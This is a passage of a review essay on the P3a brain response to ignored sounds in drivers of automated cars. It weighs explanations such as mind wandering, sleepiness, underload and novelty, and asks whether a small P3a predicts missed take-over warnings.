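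Better evidence that relevance affects the P3a comes from experiments that changed the role of the stimuli. In *Novelty detection is enhanced when attention is otherwise engaged*, unusual pictures produced a smaller P3a because they were irrelevant to the task, not because of memory load. The Utrecht students who listened for a tone also had a larger P3a to environmental sounds than those who did not. But in both experiments, the larger response occurred when participants had to respond to something in the same stream, whereas drivers on the test track did not have to respond to any sound in the headphones in any drive.

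The relevance explanation therefore works only if we also assume that steering makes drivers listen more closely to everything, including a laugh in the headphones that they know is unimportant. This may be true, since a driver who is alert for a horn probably can't ignore other sounds until the brain has identified them. But a Level 2 supervisor should be alert for a horn too, so the P3a at Level 2 should be closer in size to the P3a in manual driving than to the P3a at Level 3. On the track it was closer to the P3a at Level 3, although the estimates are too uncertain to rule the explanation out.

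### Sleepiness, wandering thoughts and shrinking capacity

Drivers with little to do may respond less to sounds because their minds are wandering. In *Detecting and Quantifying Mind Wandering during Simulated Driving* (Baldwin, Roberts and colleagues, 2017), nine people drove a monotonous stretch of motorway for 20 minutes, did a tedious task with digits, and then drove the route in the opposite direction, repeating this on five days. When a tone sounded, they reported on a touchscreen whether they had been thinking about driving or about something else. The next tone came at a random time 30 to 90 seconds after they answered.

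The drivers reported mind wandering at 70% of the tones. The P3a was smaller at those tones than when they reported thinking about driving. It was also smaller in the second drive of the day than in the first. Based on the model's coefficients, the differences at the front of the head were about 2.9 microvolts for mind wandering and 2.5 microvolts for the second drive.

Drivers had to respond to the tones in this experiment, so the measured brain response may have included some P3b, and there was no standard tone whose response could be subtracted. The analysis also let the overall size of the brain response vary between drivers but assumed that mind wandering had the same effect on each of them. With nine drivers, this assumption overstates how certain the result is for drivers in general. Still, the direction of the effect fits the low-arousal explanation, and the drivers were steering,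 so the explanation does not depend on automation.

Cahn and Polich found a larger P3a when participants' minds wandered, whereas Baldwin and colleagues found a smaller one. Their comparisons may explain the difference, since Cahn and Polich compared mind wandering with concentrating on the body, and Baldwin and colleagues compared it with attending to the road and expecting the next tone. A wandering mind may be more open to sounds than one absorbed in an inner task, but less open than an attentive driver's.

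Mind wandering would have to be very common at Level 3 to explain the track result by itself. Suppose it halves the P3a, and drivers' minds wander 20% of the time in manual driving. The average manual response is then 90% of its full size. The estimated drop at Level 3 was about 40% of the manual response, which would leave about 54% of full size. Drivers' minds would have to wander about 92% of the time at Level 3 to produce that average.

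If minds already wandered 70% of the time in manual driving, as Baldwin and colleagues' drivers reported, the average response would be 65% of full size in manual driving and would have to be 39% at Level 3. Mind wandering could not lower it that far under this assumption, because even constant mind wandering would only reduce the response to 50%. A true drop near the bottom of its confidence interval would be easier to explain, because if minds wandered 20% of the time in manual driving, they would have to wander about 40% of the time at Level 3.

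**Sleepiness.** The separate fatigue report from the same track gives some support for low arousal at Level 3. Figalová and colleagues state in the abstract that sleepiness was higher at Level 3 than in both other drives, but the results show a significant difference only between Level 3 and manual driving. Sleepiness seems a poor explanation for the smaller P3a at Level 2, because drivers were not clearly sleepier there than in manual driving.

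The ratings may have missed some sleepiness, however. After each drive, participants drove the car back to the starting point themselves before filling in the questionnaire. A few minutes at the wheel could have woken up a drowsy driver. Ratings or eyelid measurements taken during the drive would give a better test.

The timing of the effect could also help explain it. *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (2021) cites earlier studies suggesting that drivers with nothing else to do may show fatigue after as little as 15 minutes. The track drives lasted 17 minutes. If fatigue caused the smaller P3a, the gap between manual and automated driving should have been small in the first block of sounds and largest in the last. If sounds instead became less relevant as soon as the car took over, the gap should have been there from the start. Figalová and colleagues have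 made their data public, so it may be possible to check this without a new experiment.

Cahn and Polich's results are also hard to explain by sleepiness. Seven of the 16 meditators said they had felt drowsy while meditating, but the P3a fell only in the nine who stayed alert. If drowsiness lowered the P3a, the drowsy group should have shown at least as large a drop. However, ten of the 16 had felt drowsy during the mind-wandering session, so drowsiness may have reduced the response there as well.

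**Underload.** Drivers may also allocate less attention without feeling sleepy. Solís-Marcos and colleagues found a smaller P3 under automation but no difference in sleepiness, and they consider two explanations. In Young and Stanton's malleable attentional resources theory, a person's attentional capacity shrinks when a task demands little. In Hancock and Warm's account, capacity stays the same but people invest less effort.

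The earlier rule about leftover attention shows how shrinking capacity could reverse the usual prediction. A bark would take 50 units if they were available, and otherwise receives whatever the task leaves over. The numbers are again invented:

| | Total capacity | Task takes | Left over | Bark receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Automated, capacity unchanged | 100 | 20 | 80 | 50 |
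| Automated, capacity shrinks somewhat | 65 | 20 | 45 | 45 |
| Automated, capacity shrinks a lot | 50 | 20 | 30 | 30 |

The theory allows automation to either raise or lower the response, so it is compatible with both the Utrecht and the track results. Its weakness is that unless researchers measure capacity separately, they can decide afterwards how much it shrank to fit any result. Young and Stanton did have separate evidence, because drivers with more automation looked at a side task for longer per correct answer. Solís-Marcos and colleagues found no such loss of efficiency in their tone task, which was very easy.

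### The first ride in an automated car

Figalová and colleagues suggest that the excitement of a first automated ride may have drawn attention away from the sounds, whereas manual driving was routine. Some participants said that the system's novelty could have had an effect.

If excitement about the ride makes the P3a smaller, that would help explain why the Utrecht study did not find a smaller P3a under automation, since a recorded drive on a desktop screen is not very exciting. This explanation fits Level 2 reasonably well, because drivers had to learn to supervise a machine and rated the job as about as demanding as driving. It fits Level 3 less well, because drivers absorbed in the ride would probably not have rated it as so undemanding or felt sleepier afterwards, unless the excitement faded within minutes.

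Comparing the first and second automated drives would partly test whether novelty reduced the P3a. The car behaved the same way at both automated levels, apart from the staged fault, so drivers had already had 17 minutes of automation before their second automated drive. If novelty reduced the P3a, the reduction should have been larger in whichever automated drive came first. Habituation would work against this pattern by shrinking the response in later drives, and the manual drives from the same positions in the session could serve as a comparison.

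### Simulators and real cars

Figalová and colleagues attribute much of the conflict with earlier studies to the setting. People in a simulator know they are safe, feel little or no real motion, and may take less care. Other measures, such as speed, eye movements and heart rate, have also differed between simulators and real roads.

The smaller response in Solís-Marcos and colleagues' simulator counts against a general simulator effect. A useful explanation also has to identify what about a simulator changes the response, such as the danger, the motion or the difficulty of steering. Steering at a desk without any feeling of movement may be harder than steering a real car, and the Utrecht students were less experienced drivers. Manual driving could therefore have taken more of their attention and left less for the sounds. On the track, manual driving was easy, but a mistake could have had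 real consequences, which may have kept drivers alert.

The automated conditions differed at least as much, because only the Utrecht students could not intervene. Responsibility for the car may affect the response more than whether the car is real. Researchers could test this in one simulator by showing everyone the same automated drive and telling only half the participants that they might need to intervene. The steering wheel would have to work for that half, and no failure should occur until the measurements are complete.

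Boredom is another explanation that Figalová and colleagues apply inconsistently. They suggest that people in the stationary condition at Utrecht had a larger P3a because they were bored and turned to the sounds for distraction. Level 3 drivers on the track also had nothing to do, yet their P3a was small. Perhaps they had enough to look at in a moving car, or preferred their own thoughts to the sounds. Without a measure of boredom or of what people were thinking about, researchers can use boredom to explain a large response in one study and a small one in another.

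### Distraction or openness to a siren

Even if researchers knew why the P3a had changed, they would still have to decide whether the change was good for the driver. If a laugh in the headphones evokes a large P3a in someone merging into traffic, an irrelevant sound may have drawn their attention away from the road. But the same readiness to respond might help them notice a siren a minute later.

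Researchers have interpreted a smaller P3a in opposite ways. Kamal and colleagues treat it as a sign that people were better protected from distraction. Cahn and Polich see it as a possible benefit of meditation, and point to a study in which children with ADHD had a larger P3a to irrelevant sounds than other children did. Figalová and colleagues worry that a smaller P3a in automated cars means drivers are less aware of their surroundings.

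The oddball test can't show which of these judgements is right, because drivers are allowed to ignore all of its sounds, including the barks and laughs. To find out whether a large response is harmful, researchers need to know what happened to the driving. In a manual drive, they could compare steering in the two seconds after each novel sound with steering after standard tones. If a large P3a regularly comes before a late correction, the sound probably distracted the driver. If steering stays the same, the driver may have had enough attention for both the sound and the steering.

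The memory experiment lacked a similar check. Kamal and colleagues note that they would have had to repeat the tasks in silence to learn whether the sounds made people's memory worse. In the experiment by Solís-Marcos and colleagues, drivers reacted to the tones increasingly quickly over the first four drives, while the P3 declined. Practice may have let them do the tone task with less attention, so a shrinking P3 need not mean that they were getting worse at it.

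Whether a larger response is desirable also depends on what the driver has to do. At Level 2, as in manual driving, a moment's distraction can mean missing something on the road. At Level 3, the driver doesn't have to watch the road while the car is in charge, so a moment's distraction does little harm. Openness to sounds is then mostly an advantage, and a small P3a is more concerning than a large one.

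### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Several changes to the usual experiment would affect the gap between manual and automated driving differently under each explanation. The table assumes that the P3a starts out smaller under automation, as on the track:

| Change | Competition | Relevance | Low arousal | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some sounds tell the driver about the road | Similar gap for all sounds | Larger gap for those sounds | Similar gap for all sounds | Similar gap for all sounds |
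| Drivers repeat the drives on several days | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap follows sleepiness | Gap shrinks |
| Drivers have caffeine beforehand | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap shrinks | Gap stays |
| Manual driving becomes harder | Manual P3a falls | Manual P3a stays or rises | Manual P3a stays or rises | Manual P3a stays |

Relevant and irrelevant sounds must be equally striking, and a horn and a laugh are not. One solution is to teach drivers what the sounds mean. The researchers could prepare many variants of a wooden knock and a metallic ping, then teach half of the drivers that knocks mean an object is close to the track and the other half that pings do. Drivers would not have to respond, but an object should actually be there often enough for them to believe what they were taught. Each type of sound would then be relevant to half of the drivers and irrelevant to the rest.

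This design requires a large sample. Suppose automation changes the response to relevant sounds by d = 0.5 and does not change the response to irrelevant ones. If the two changes vary equally and independently between drivers, the effect size for the difference between them is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. The earlier formula gives

n = 7.85/0.125 + 2

or 65 drivers. If the difference is only half as large, the study needs about 254. A null result would also leave one version of the relevance explanation standing, in which steering makes drivers listen more closely to every sound.

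Repeated drives would be an easier way to test the effect of novelty. Baldwin and colleagues found no significant change in the P3a over five days, although it fell from the first drive to the second on each day. A study could therefore compare manual and automated driving over a week, reversing the order each day. If the P3a difference between the two is as large on the fifth day as on the first, the excitement of a first ride can't be the main cause.

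The same drivers could report their sleepiness on each drive. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) describes a Level 3 study on a closed circuit in which drivers gave spoken ratings at set points, and warns that the question may briefly restore attention. It would be best to ask in the pauses between blocks of sounds, equally often in every drive, and to record eyelid closure throughout. Drivers could also say then whether they had been thinking about the ride or something else.

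Measuring sleepiness shows only whether it changes along with the P3a. A caffeine experiment would test more directly whether sleepiness causes the change. Each driver would complete the manual and automated drives twice, once after ordinary coffee and once after decaffeinated, without knowing which they had drunk. Caffeine might enlarge the P3a in every condition, so the test is whether it does so more under automation than in manual driving.

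## Whether the response predicts a missed warning

Whatever makes the P3a smaller in an automated car, the worry is that a driver who barely responds to a bark may also miss a take-over request. Van der Heiden and colleagues draw this connection from their simulator results and recommend testing auditory alerts carefully before carmakers use them. The inference holds only if a small P3a means that the driver has less attention for important sounds as well as unimportant ones, and if the shortage is large enough to make the driver miss a real warning or respond too late.

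### How a warning differs from a bark

Drivers in a passive test know that they can ignore a bark in the headphones. A take-over request is important, and drivers have usually learned what it sounds like and how to respond. They may therefore filter out barks and still notice the request at once.

Carmakers can also make the request loud, repeat it, and combine it with a light or a vibration. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping, requires a moving car to add, within four seconds after the request starts, a signal that the driver can feel. Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, cite several studies in which requests that used more than one sense, such as sight and hearing, worked better than those that used only one.

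Suppose a takeover request uses a chime and a vibration, and a driver misses each 10% of the time, independently of the other. The driver then misses both only 1% of the time. If a phone task doubles the misses for the chime alone, that rate rises to 2%, and if it doubles the misses for both signals, the rate rises to 4%. A driver could therefore pay much less attention to sounds and still notice nearly every request.

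Noticing the request is also only the first step in taking over. In the experiment by Berger and colleagues, 45 people watched videos of a drive and had to change lane or speed after a cue. They responded in 585 ms on average when the cue told them which task was coming and in 628 ms when it didn't. A word task that interrupted them after the cue, as a phone call might, reduced this advantage from 50 to 37 ms. Drivers can hear a request and still lose time working out what to do or dealing with a phone, and the P3a to a bark doesn't show either delay.

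These differences suggest that a small P3a exaggerates the risk of missing a request. However, a request may come after an hour in which the car has made no sound, while the rare sounds in an oddball test come several times a minute. A driver who isn't expecting anything may be slower to understand a chime than a test participant who has been hearing sounds throughout.

### Missed alarms in simulated cockpits

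In several experiments, busy people have shown inattentional deafness, the failure to notice a clearly audible sound. *The unnoticed zoo*, a study of animal sounds hidden in music, describes the best-known demonstration, by Macdonald and Lavie. Of 28 people doing an easy visual task, 21 reported hearing a brief tone, but only seven did when the task was hard. In *Load-induced inattentional deafness*, people who had to detect sounds repeatedly during a visual search detected 81% of them when the search was easy and 55% when it was hard. However, Murphy and colleagues did not find the effect in four experiments in which the main task was itself a listening task.

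*P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* (Giraudet, St-Louis and colleagues, 2015) reports the brain's response to alarms that people missed. Fifteen engineering students in Toulouse watched short clips of a cockpit display and decided after each one whether the aircraft could land. In the easy trials they only had to check that two moving cursors were near the centre. In the hard trials they also had to account for heading and wind, which changed how far off-centre the cursors could be.

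Each clip contained a tone. Four times in five it was at 1900 Hz, and otherwise it was an "alarm" at 1950 Hz, which the students had to report with a button after making their landing decision. They missed more alarms as the work became harder, and the P300 at the back of the head became smaller:

| | Tones only | Easy landing decisions | Hard landing decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed alarms | 3.0% | 21.7% | 31.9% |
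| P300 to alarms | 6.1 µV | 1.6 µV | −0.8 µV |
| P300 expected if only missed alarms lost it | 6.1 µV | 4.9 µV | 4.3 µV |

The last row is a check on whether missed alarms alone could explain the smaller P300. Giraudet and colleagues averaged the responses to all alarms in a condition, whether or not the student reported them. If only detected alarms evoke a P300, the average will shrink whenever people miss more alarms. Assuming 6.3 microvolts for every detected alarm and zero for every missed one, the average should still have been above 4 microvolts in the hard trials. It fell much further, so the response to detected alarms probably shrank as well, or came too late for the measurement window of 520 to 570 ms.

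Students who missed more alarms had a smaller P300. The correlation was −0.79 in the easy trials and −0.45 in the hard ones, where it was not significant. With 15 people, the two correlations are not clearly different, so they do not show that the link disappears under high load. Part of the link also comes from averaging, since a student who misses many alarms has more responses without a P300 in the average.

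The students may have heard some of the missed alarms and then forgotten them, because they had to give their landing decision before reporting the tone. When they only listened for tones, they had no decision to give first, so Giraudet and colleagues rely mostly on the comparison between easy and hard decisions. The tones also differed in pitch by less than 3%, which made these alarms much less distinctive than a real one.

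In *Benchmarking cEEGrid and Solid Gel-Based Electrodes to Classify Inattentional Deafness*, Somon, Giebeler and colleagues (2022) compared brain responses to detected and missed alarms. Ten people with flying experience made two demanding approaches and landings in a moving simulator. They pulled a trigger when they heard a target sound, a short chirp that rose or fell in pitch. They missed 34.7% of the targets. The brain responded to both detected and missed targets with an N1, but only detected targets evoked a P300. The difference between the responses became significant only after about half a second.

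These experiments link brain responses to missed alarms, but people had to respond to the alarms, so the P300 was mainly a P3b. The researchers also measured the response to the same alarm that the person caught or missed. The absence of a P3b after a missed alarm is therefore a sign of the failure itself and does not show that a weak response to a bark could have predicted it.

An experiment with sounds unrelated to the main task comes closer to the passive test. In *The effects of visual working memory load on detection and neural processing*, a heavier visual memory load made people worse at detecting sounds at medium and high volume, and the P3 to those sounds was smaller. But people missed the sounds on only a few trials. They also had to report what they heard, which gave them a reason to listen that drivers in a passive test don't have. Even if load reduces both the P3 and detection,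 the P3 doesn't necessarily predict who will miss a sound when everyone is under the same load.

### Whether a small response comes before a lapse

The Utrecht group has made the stronger claim that the P3a to probe sounds predicts whether people will later fail to detect something. If so, a small response could warn of a miss before it happens. The experiments that come closest to testing this used stimuli that people were attending to, so they support the claim only indirectly.

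O'Connell, Dockree and colleagues (2009), in *Uncovering the Neural Signature of Lapsing Attention*, had 21 people watch a pattern that changed every 800 ms and press a key when they noticed an occasional pattern that stayed for 1,120 ms. Everyone had spotted all the long patterns in a short practice session, but they missed 36% in the experiment itself, so these misses are good examples of lapses in attention.

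Each ordinary change of pattern evoked a positive wave at the front of the head, called the frontal P3. This wave was smaller in the few seconds before a missed target than before a detected one. Alpha power at the back of the head began to rise earlier, about 20 seconds before a miss. The brain's basic visual responses were the same before detected and missed targets, so people were still seeing the patterns normally.

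The frontal P3 in this experiment may not be the same response as the P3a to a bark. It also appeared when a pattern stayed on for longer than usual and nothing on the screen had changed, so O'Connell and colleagues interpret it as part of how people keep track of time in the task. Drivers who are ignoring a sound in their headphones, such as a laugh, are not keeping track of time in this way.

In a student thesis from Utrecht, *Exploring the Shared and Distinct Neural Substrates Associated with Lapses*, Canny (2023) found that the frontal P3 was smaller before lapses in a listening version of the task as well as in the visual one. The reduction is therefore not specific to vision, but people in the listening version were attending to the sounds, unlike in a passive test.

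Other tasks give similar results. In *The P300 as a Marker of Waning Attention and Error Propensity*, people had to respond to most stimuli and withhold their response to a few. The brain's response to the ordinary stimulus just before one of those few differed depending on whether the person was about to make an error. *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit*, a 2026 review, describes another monitoring task in which the P3 shrank before missed targets and alpha power rose about 10 seconds beforehand.

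Baldwin and colleagues found that when drivers' minds were wandering, tones they had to respond to produced a smaller P3a. The P3a to ignored sounds could plausibly also fall before a lapse, but the study compared the P3a with what drivers reported thinking about, not with whether they missed a later event.

Even if this effect were reliable, it would be hard to use to predict whether a driver will miss a particular warning. O'Connell and colleagues excluded seven volunteers who made too few hits or misses to give a stable average. The remaining participants saw about 200 targets each, and the difference in the frontal P3 appeared only after averaging over dozens of misses.

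### When the P3a and behaviour disagree

A sound can evoke a large P3a without affecting what a person does. In *The dissociation between the P3a event‐related potential and behavioral distraction*, people did a visual task while hearing standard, deviant and novel sounds. The researchers varied how much the sounds revealed about whether and when a visual target would appear. Deviant and novel sounds always evoked a P3a, but they impaired performance only when they carried information about the target. The researchers conclude that the brain automatically evaluates a surprising sound as possibly important, and that the sound's effect on behaviour depends on later processing.

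This is encouraging for warnings, because a take-over request carries a lot of information about what will happen next. A bark carries no such information, so barks may be less useful for predicting how drivers will respond to a request. The P3a to a bark might fall while the later processing that makes a request effective remains intact, or the reverse.

Surprising sounds can also delay action after attracting attention. *The Involuntary Capture of Attention by Sound* reports that novel sounds slowed responses in an unrelated visual task, both on the trial with the sound and on the next one. Both delays were longer in older adults. An unfamiliar, startling alert might likewise briefly keep a driver's attention from moving to the road.

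Novel sounds aren't always harmful, however. In *Task-Irrelevant Novel Sounds have Antithetical Effects on Visual Target Processing*, a novel sound increased the P3 to the next visual target in young adults but reduced it in old adults. In *Increased Amplitude of the P3a ERP Component as a Neurocognitive Marker*, which compared healthy adults with two groups of people with mild cognitive impairment, the group with the largest late P3a detected the fewest visual targets. Comparing P3a size between drivers who differ in age or health could therefore be a misleading way to judge who is best prepared to take over.

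According to *Neurophysiology of Sleep-Deprivation Part 1*, a 2026 review, sleep-deprived people have a smaller P3a to irrelevant sounds, and such sounds often disturb their work less. Their P3 to target sounds is also smaller and later, so in sleep-deprived people a weak response to a bark probably goes with a weaker response to important sounds. The small P3a in automated cars is therefore more likely to predict missed warnings if it is caused by low arousal than if drivers have simply decided that sounds outside the task don't matter.

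The driving studies give mixed evidence. Solís-Marcos and colleagues found that the P3 to target tones fell under automation, but drivers did the tone task just as well. In the Utrecht simulator, the P3a was smaller during the recorded drive than in front of a still picture, but students in the active group responded to target tones almost equally fast in both conditions. Van der Heiden and colleagues call this a dissociation between detecting potentially relevant sounds and reacting to clearly relevant ones.

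That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. Of the three conditions, the students' average reaction time was shortest where the P3a was largest and longest where it was smallest, as a link would predict. The study had less than a 40% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed. In a separate analysis, van der Heiden and colleagues found that the data were 2.6 times as likely if the driving condition affected reaction time as if it didn't, which is very weak evidence. They also cite an on-road experiment by Wester in which people responded to target tones more slowly when driving than when not driving.

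The students were also expecting frequent targets, so they could probably lose some attention without slowing down much. The same loss would slow a driver more if they hadn't heard a request all week.

### What spoken messages add

Measuring how drivers respond to a warning removes the need to infer their response from brain waves. In *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention*, Pi-Ruano, Fort and colleagues (2024) tested spoken versions of the messages on electronic motorway signs. Their 39 participants took a monotonous simulated drive, steering a car that controlled its own speed (Level 1 automation). They had to take back full control when a sign displayed a message about roadworks that required a lane change.

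Drivers responded an average of 67 metres before the sign with text alone, and 158 metres before it when a spoken message was added. At 110 km/h, the speed limit on the straight sections, the difference gives a driver about three more seconds. Drivers also became slightly better at telling critical messages from informative ones.

Much of the gain in distance came from drivers receiving the information sooner. The spoken message began 250 metres before the sign and ended while the text was still too far away to read comfortably. This is an advantage of sound in a car, but it doesn't show that people process a spoken message faster than a written one.

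Pi-Ruano and colleagues also argue that the spoken messages kept drivers more alert between signs. Participants who began with the spoken messages reacted to the brake lights of the car in front in 1.8 seconds, compared with about 2.15 seconds for those who began with text alone. The difference between the groups was the same whether or not messages were being spoken. This could be a lasting effect of the first block or an existing difference between the groups. The group that began with spoken messages scored higher on a questionnaire about paying attention in daily life.

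The researchers measured alpha, beta and theta power but not the P3a, so the experiment can't link the P3a with missed messages. Drivers responded correctly to at least 97% of the messages in every condition, which left few misses to study but shows that sounds with a clear meaning can work very well in a dull, partly automated drive.

### Measuring the P3a and taking over in the same drivers

No published study appears to have measured both the P3a to ignored sounds and take-over performance in the same drivers. Van der Heiden's doctoral thesis covers both in separate experiments. The first part measures the P3a, and the second tests ways to help drivers respond, including an early alert before the urgent one. The early alerts made the return to manual control safer, but the experiments don't show whether drivers with a small P3a benefited more from them or had more trouble without them.

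One reason for the gap may be that missed requests are rare. If drivers missed 2% of requests in one condition and 4% in another, an experiment would need about 1,140 requests in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers can't simply give each driver dozens of requests, because drivers soon learn to expect them.

Response time is easier to study than missed warnings because every request gives a measurement. Researchers could play the usual sounds during an automated drive, stop them, and issue a single unexpected take-over request shortly afterwards. If the true correlation between P3a size and take-over time were −0.3, they would need about 85 drivers to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

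Age could produce a correlation in such a study even if attention to sounds played no part, because older drivers may have a different P3a and also take over more slowly. A better design would test each driver twice, for instance with and without a phone task, and check whether the drivers whose P3a falls most also have the largest increase in takeover time. Eye tracking in the same drives would show whether the P3a adds any information beyond where the driver was looking.

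Researchers could play one bark a few seconds before each request and compare the brain responses to barks that came before fast and slow reactions, but they would need about 2,750 drivers with one request each. That number would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.6 microvolts, the difference between manual and automated driving in the Utrecht study, if the brain response to a single sound has a standard deviation of 15 microvolts. With 85 drivers, each group would have about 42 barks, and the difference between the groups would have a standard error of 3.3 microvolts, twice the difference in the Utrecht study.

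### Comparing designs and monitoring drivers

The P3a is most useful for comparing designs in groups of drivers. A carmaker could play the same barks and laughs while drivers use two different displays, then compare the responses. A smaller P3a with one display would suggest that it occupies drivers more. It would not show that they miss more take-over requests, so the carmaker should still test take-overs with both displays.

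Designers could also use candidate alerts as the rare sounds. They would have to match the alerts for loudness and length and limit repetition, as with any novel sounds. The P3a could then help shorten a list of candidates before a more expensive experiment measures how quickly and correctly drivers take over.

Van der Heiden and colleagues found that listening for a target tone increased the P3a to other sounds. They suggest that a car might give its driver a simple listening task to keep them receptive to alerts, much as Scheer proposed for pilots. Nobody has shown that this helps drivers notice a rare request, and many would probably find the beeps annoying enough to switch them off.

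Monitoring one driver during a journey is much harder because it requires electrodes, many sounds and averaging over a long period. Newer equipment solves some of the electrode problems. Somon and colleagues recorded from flexible strips of printed electrodes stuck around the ears, but they had to discard the ear recordings of two of their ten participants because of noise.

They also trained a program to decide whether a person had detected a single target sound, using the signal from the first second after it. The program was right about 71% of the time with the ear electrodes and 73% with scalp electrodes, compared with 50% for guessing. In another flight-simulator study, *Classification of Electrophysiological Signatures With Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Massé, Bartheye and Fabre, 2022), a program trained on all participants reached 76.4%. A program trained on one person's data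 reached 90.5% in the best case.

At these rates, a program would raise many false alarms in a car. Suppose it correctly classifies 72% of missed requests and 72% of noticed ones, and a driver misses 2% of requests. Out of 1,000 requests, it would flag 14 of the 20 missed ones and 274 that the driver had noticed, so only about 5% of its flags would be correct. The program also works only after the sound has played, when the car can more simply check whether the driver has taken the wheel.

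Current rules for driver monitoring rely on behaviour that the car can observe. The EU's General Safety Regulation (2019/2144) requires systems that warn drowsy and distracted drivers, and the distraction warning has been compulsory in all newly registered cars since July 2026. The drowsiness system can use steering and lane keeping. The distraction system tracks the driver's gaze and, above 50 km/h, must warn a driver who looks down and away from the road for more than about three and a half seconds. For Level 3 lane keeping, UN Regulation No. 157 requires the car to confirm that the driver is available to take over by detecting at least two signs of availability in the past 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or use of the controls. Neither regulation requires EEG or a test of whether the driver is attending to sounds.
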